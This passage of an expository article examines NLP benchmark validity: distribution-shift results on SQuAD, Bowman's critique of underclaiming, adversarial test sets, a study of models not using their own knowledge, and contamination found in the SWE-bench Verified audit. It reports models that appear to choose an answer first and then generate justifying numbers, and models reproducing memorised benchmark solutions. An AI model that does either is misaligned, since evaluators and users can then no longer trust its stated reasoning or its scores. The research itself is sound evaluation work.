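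Let $L_S$ be a model's loss on the old test set $S$ and $L_{S'}$ its loss on the new one. $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ and $L_{\mathcal{D}'}$ are its expected losses on the two sources. The difference has three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'}) + (L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})$$

The first part of the gap becomes large if developers have tuned their models to the old test set for years. The second part is the effect of changing the source, and the third is sampling noise. New Wikipedia articles are practically the same source, so a large drop on them would have been a sign of tuning, but the average difference was only 1.5 points of F1. Tuning should also have made the new scores level off among the models with the highest SQuAD scores, but the new scores kept rising almost in step with the old ones.

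| New test set | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | $R^2$ | Slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 0.91 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 0.89 | 1.36 |

Miller and colleagues got the last two columns by plotting each model's new score against its SQuAD score and fitting a straight line. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, and the slope is how much the new score rises for each extra point on SQuAD. All four fits are close, so a model's SQuAD score was a good predictor of its score on text from elsewhere.

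A close fit is compatible with a large drop because $R^2$ measures how near the points are to the best line, wherever that line is. If every model scored exactly 20 points lower on the new test, $R^2$ would be a perfect 1. The Amazon results show both features at once:

| | SQuAD F1 | Amazon F1 | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
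| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| Jenga | 82.8 | 64.1 | 18.7 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

Models that score higher on SQuAD mostly score higher on Amazon reviews too, but all of their scores drop far more than people's do. The slope of 1.36 means that the drop shrinks by about 3.6 points for every ten points gained on SQuAD.

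The fit is also less useful for comparing models with similar scores, since the $R^2$ of 0.89 depends partly on including some models that are much weaker than others. XLNet was 0.2 points ahead of XLNet-123 on SQuAD but 4 points behind on Amazon. In a more extreme case, the 100 BERT runs had nearly identical MNLI scores but very different accuracy on subject-object swaps.

Miller and colleagues ran the same comparison with Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. SQuAD scores still predicted the results fairly well, though less well than they predicted results on ordinary text, with an $R^2$ of 0.72 for AddSent and 0.79 for AddOneSent. AddSent uses the worst sentence for each model, but that can explain only part of the poorer fit, because AddOneSent picks a sentence at random and its fit was also poorer. The slopes were about 1.5, so models that improved on SQuAD tended to improve even more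 on the altered passages.

This is strong evidence that held-out scores have some value, but it is not evidence that the models read as people do. Models that all rely on the same shortcut can still differ in general quality, and their scores can still fall close to a line. People scored well above the line on the Reddit and Amazon data.

A drop in scores on new text doesn't have to come from syntax either. The SQuAD paper measured how much a question's structure differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. Miller and colleagues used this measure to calculate how far scores would fall on Reddit text if nothing but the mix of easy and hard structures had changed. They got 1.9 points, but the actual drop was 14.0. Differences in answer types and the reasoning required didn't explain much of the drop either.

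### Old failures and newer models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to a habit of citing the failures of old models as if current ones shared them. One of his examples is Linzen's paper, which cites Jia and Liang's 2017 results in support of a claim about "current deep learning systems". Those results came from networks without the kind of pre-training that BERT introduced to many researchers a year later. Bowman collects F1 scores for two newer networks:

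| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

If every point short of 100 counts as error, error on AddSent fell by about half in two years, from 61 to 31. Although this comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because ReasoNet was the best of the 2017 models on SQuAD but not on AddSent, the improvement is still striking. BERT scored six points higher than ReasoNet on SQuAD. The slope that Miller and colleagues found would suggest a gain of about nine points on AddSent, but the actual gain was 25.

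Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers about pre-trained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. A reader who surveys the field therefore compares the successes of new models with the weaknesses of old ones. The difference between old and new models can be large. On one test of commonsense reasoning, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, released in 2020, scored 96%.

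He thinks exaggerated pessimism does practical harm. If researchers tell a company that its system doesn't understand language, and the company can see that the system works, it has little reason to believe their warnings that the system is biased. Such pessimism also makes it harder to persuade anyone to prepare for more capable systems.

Bowman suggests that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the researchers designed the test to trick that model or one like it. Someone reporting the HANS result would then write that BERT failed most of the cases that contradict a shortcut, and that the test was designed to catch models using such shortcuts. They would also state that BERT is a 2018 network, fine-tuned on MNLI, and far weaker than current models.

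Bowman's criticism of Linzen is fair but limited. Linzen's paper also cites the HANS results for BERT, a model then less than two years old, and his argument about shared sources doesn't depend on any one model. Bowman had no AddSent results for the best models of 2021 and could say only that there was no reason to expect the old failures to carry over. Some have carried over in a milder form. Irrelevant text still lowered the scores of reasoning models in 2025, and GPT-4o still got nearly a fifth of HANS wrong. It would be careless to assume either way whether newer models share a weakness found in older ones.

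### Test sets made from a model's mistakes

Some researchers responded to high held-out scores by collecting examples that a strong model gets wrong. Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues published in 2020, is the best-known dataset of this kind for natural language inference. A writer receives a premise and a target label, then tries to write a hypothesis that fits the label but is misclassified by a model answering in real time. Test sets of this kind generally keep only the successful attempts. Nie and colleagues repeated the process in rounds, and the last round is the hardest.

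The set has stayed difficult. *Lost in Inference* tested models with up to 405 billion parameters on the set's last round, and none scored above 70%, although the best models reached 80 to 90% on some other inference benchmarks. Bowman argues that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", because any model that ever makes a mistake would score zero on a test made only of its own mistakes. If so, the low scores don't show that these models are still bad at inference.

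A problem can arise, for example, when researchers build a test set from all of model A's errors and then score two other models on it.

| Model | Accuracy on all examples | Its errors | Accuracy on A's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | – | 0% |
| B | 97% | All are also errors of A | 40% |
| C | 95% | Unrelated to A's | 95% |

B is the best of the three, yet C appears far better than B on the new test. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that this encourages developers to make models that are different but not better. A developer could get a better score just by avoiding A's training text, because the new model would then make different mistakes.

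They also object that selecting for failure removes examples of whatever A already does well, so a later model could lose one of those skills without scoring any lower. Bowman adds that some labels are arguable. Even a careful person will disagree with the majority on some examples, and would score zero on a test made only of those. *Lost in Inference* looked at 40 of the MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had got "wrong" and found some ambiguity in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 people chose the model's answer. In another, most of the 100 chose the model's answer over MNLI's official label. A test set made from that model's MNLI errors would mostly measure whether other models give the same answers as it does on examples where reasonable people disagree.

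Bowman and Dahl would rather improve the ordinary held-out test. They want it to cover the whole skill without artifacts that let a model score well by other means, have reliable labels and enough examples to detect small differences, and penalize socially biased models to some degree. They conclude that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark.

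A larger test set alone would not have exposed the overlap shortcut. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. If counterexamples were as rare in that set as in MNLI's training data, it would contain about 330 of them. A network that failed them all would lose 0.07 points of accuracy, only about 1.4 times the standard error of a score of 86.7% on a set that size. Researchers would still have to make the counterexamples more common or score them separately, as HANS does.

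The dispute is narrower than it appears, because neither HANS nor a contrast set is a collection of one model's mistakes. Linzen favours tests that experts write to describe correct behaviour over tests meant to fool a particular system. Bowman and Dahl accept expert-written sets for studying specific failures and recommend contrast sets for correcting artifacts. They do not want experts alone to write the main benchmark, because experts tend to write about the constructions they already study.

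### Rules that the training data don't settle

A test can also require a rule that nothing in the training data favored over a shortcut. Suppose every training pair whose hypothesis repeats the premise's words is labeled "entailment". Labeling by word overlap then gives the same answers on those pairs as judging entailment correctly. A network that learns the shortcut has fit its training data well, but with a different rule from the one the test's author intended.

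MNLI contains some counterexamples, but so few that this description is nearly right. The retraining experiments with HANS provide a clearer case. The only passives in the added training data were non-entailed, and after training on them BERT rejected every entailed passive too. Rejecting all passives fit those added examples as well as the correct rule did.

Linzen answers that people would not be misled so easily, because they would assume from the start that a language task calls for grammar and would be hard to persuade to ignore it. He is probably right, and a user whose system confuses payer and payee won't care that the training data were ambiguous. But because the data were ambiguous, "BERT generalised differently from people" fits the evidence better than "BERT can't learn syntax". The first description also suggests trying different training data before changing the model's design.

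The excuse is weaker for a prompted language model because its prompt describes the task in words. A model that understands the question "Does the second sentence follow from the first?" doesn't have to infer the rule from examples.

### Having knowledge without using it

A model may answer wrongly because it lacks some information or because it has the information and doesn't use it. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) separate these causes by asking a model to compare two things ("Which river is longer, the Danube or the Rhine?") and separately asking it for the two numbers. If the model gives lengths of 2,850 km for the Danube and 1,230 km for the Rhine but names the Rhine as longer, lack of knowledge can't be the reason for the error.

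They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of comparison, including the heights of mountains and the populations of cities. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first name would score 50%. For every model, ranking the pairs by its own numbers would have been substantially more accurate than its direct answers. The smallest models' direct answers were barely more accurate than chance.

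Lehmann and colleagues looked at three cues that might influence the answers: which name comes first, which is more famous, and which is closer to words like "longest" in a set of word vectors. Famous mountains often really are tall, so they selected a balanced set of pairs in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the others and of whether the model's own numbers were right. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one:

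$$RR = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue right})}{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{cue wrong})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the cue makes no difference. Order had the largest effect of the three in every model, and for Qwen3-1.7B the ratio was almost 2. For order, the calculation counts whichever position the model prefers as "right". The ratios were about 1.1 to 1.25 for fame and slightly lower for word associations. The same ratio for the model's own numbers rose to about 1.5 in the largest models. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on the three cues predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers did.

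Model size affected how well models used their knowledge more than how much they knew. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much bigger models but did worse on the comparisons. The largest models tended to rely on their own numbers when these were reliable and far apart, and on cues such as fame when they were not. Using a shortcut is not always a sign of poor reasoning, since fame is a reasonable guide for someone who doesn't know how long either river is.

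The Qwen3 models were 5 to 9 points more accurate when they reasoned before answering, but they still contradicted their own numbers in many cases. Lehmann and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning and found that a model often seemed to settle on an answer first and then generate numbers to justify it. They tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

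The same method would work for syntax. A researcher could show a model "The actor was paid by the judge", ask who paid whom, and separately ask whether it follows that the actor paid the judge. A model that answers only the first question correctly has understood the sentence but failed to use that understanding. HANS scores alone can't show this, so retraining and studies of a network's internal representations are useful additions.

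### When nobody outside knows the training data

The meaning of "in-distribution" is fairly clear for a network fine-tuned on MNLI, but much less clear for a language model trained on trillions of words that its developer has not disclosed. Its training text may include grammar books that explain the passive, research papers that print examples from HANS, or the HANS file itself with all the answers. A model that memorised the file could get the same score as one that learned about passives from a grammar book, even though only the second has acquired the skill.

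Test examples that leak into the training data can widen or narrow the gap between two scores. If the ordinary test has leaked, the original score is too high, and a fresh altered set will produce a gap even if the edits make the examples no harder. If the challenge set has leaked, the gap may disappear without any improvement in skill.

*Lost in Inference* measured the first kind of effect for five inference benchmarks by searching the training text for runs of eight tokens that also appear in test examples. HANS had hardly any matches, but large parts of SNLI and MNLI matched, probably because their premises come from public sources. The overlap didn't raise the scores, which were virtually the same on the whole test set as on the examples with little or no overlap.

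That is reassuring about those training runs but not about commercial models. The researchers could do the search only because they had trained both models themselves. The smaller model scored no better than chance on HANS, MNLI and SNLI, and may have been too weak to benefit from leaked examples. A search for exact matches also misses paraphrases and new sentences made from a known template.

Stronger evidence of leakage comes from programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from public Python projects. A model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that was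 not in the problem description, and others checked for features that were not part of the problem.

These flaws are probably less common in the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their difficulty, and a faulty test makes a problem harder to solve. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. If no one could solve those 82 without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, the highest score possible without such knowledge would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 points above the best published score of 80.9%.

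Some models had prior knowledge of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, or 6.2 points on the full set. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter introduced in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the problem description did not clearly specify it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of some original problems or solutions, and Gemini did so in one case from the problem's ID number alone. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page marks it as "Flawed".

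The audit concerns code, so it doesn't establish whether models have memorised HANS or SQuAD. But it shows that public test questions get into the training data of leading models and that this can raise scores noticeably. HANS has been public since 2019 and SQuAD since 2016. For a model with undisclosed training data, newly written, unpublished sentences are the safest test.

### What a pass, a fail and a gap each support

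Part of the disagreement about "understanding" is over what the word means. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between language and the world outside it. Bowman points out that this implies nothing about how well a model can do tasks that involve only text. A translation program could have a detailed internal model of the world and still not have learned meaning in this sense. Test scores can only support claims about what a model does with particular kinds of sentence, so they can neither support nor refute Bender and Koller's claim.

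| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High scores on both labels of a diagnostic set | The model does not rely on the stated shortcut for these sentence types | Whether it uses another shortcut, memorised the set, or would handle other constructions |
| High where the shortcut is right, far below chance where it is wrong | The model behaves as if it uses the shortcut on these sentences | Whether it lacks the knowledge or doesn't use it, and whether other models share the problem |
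| A lower score after an edit, with sound labels and little noise | Something about the edit affects the model's answers | Whether the cause is syntax, vocabulary, length or a leaked original |

If the researchers altered the same examples they used for the original score, the gap also limits how many answers could have gone from right to wrong. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, at least 30% of the examples must have done so. The share could be as high as 40% if the 10% that were originally wrong all became right, because each of those would have to be balanced by another new error. This calculation doesn't work for MNLI and HANS, because they have no examples in common.
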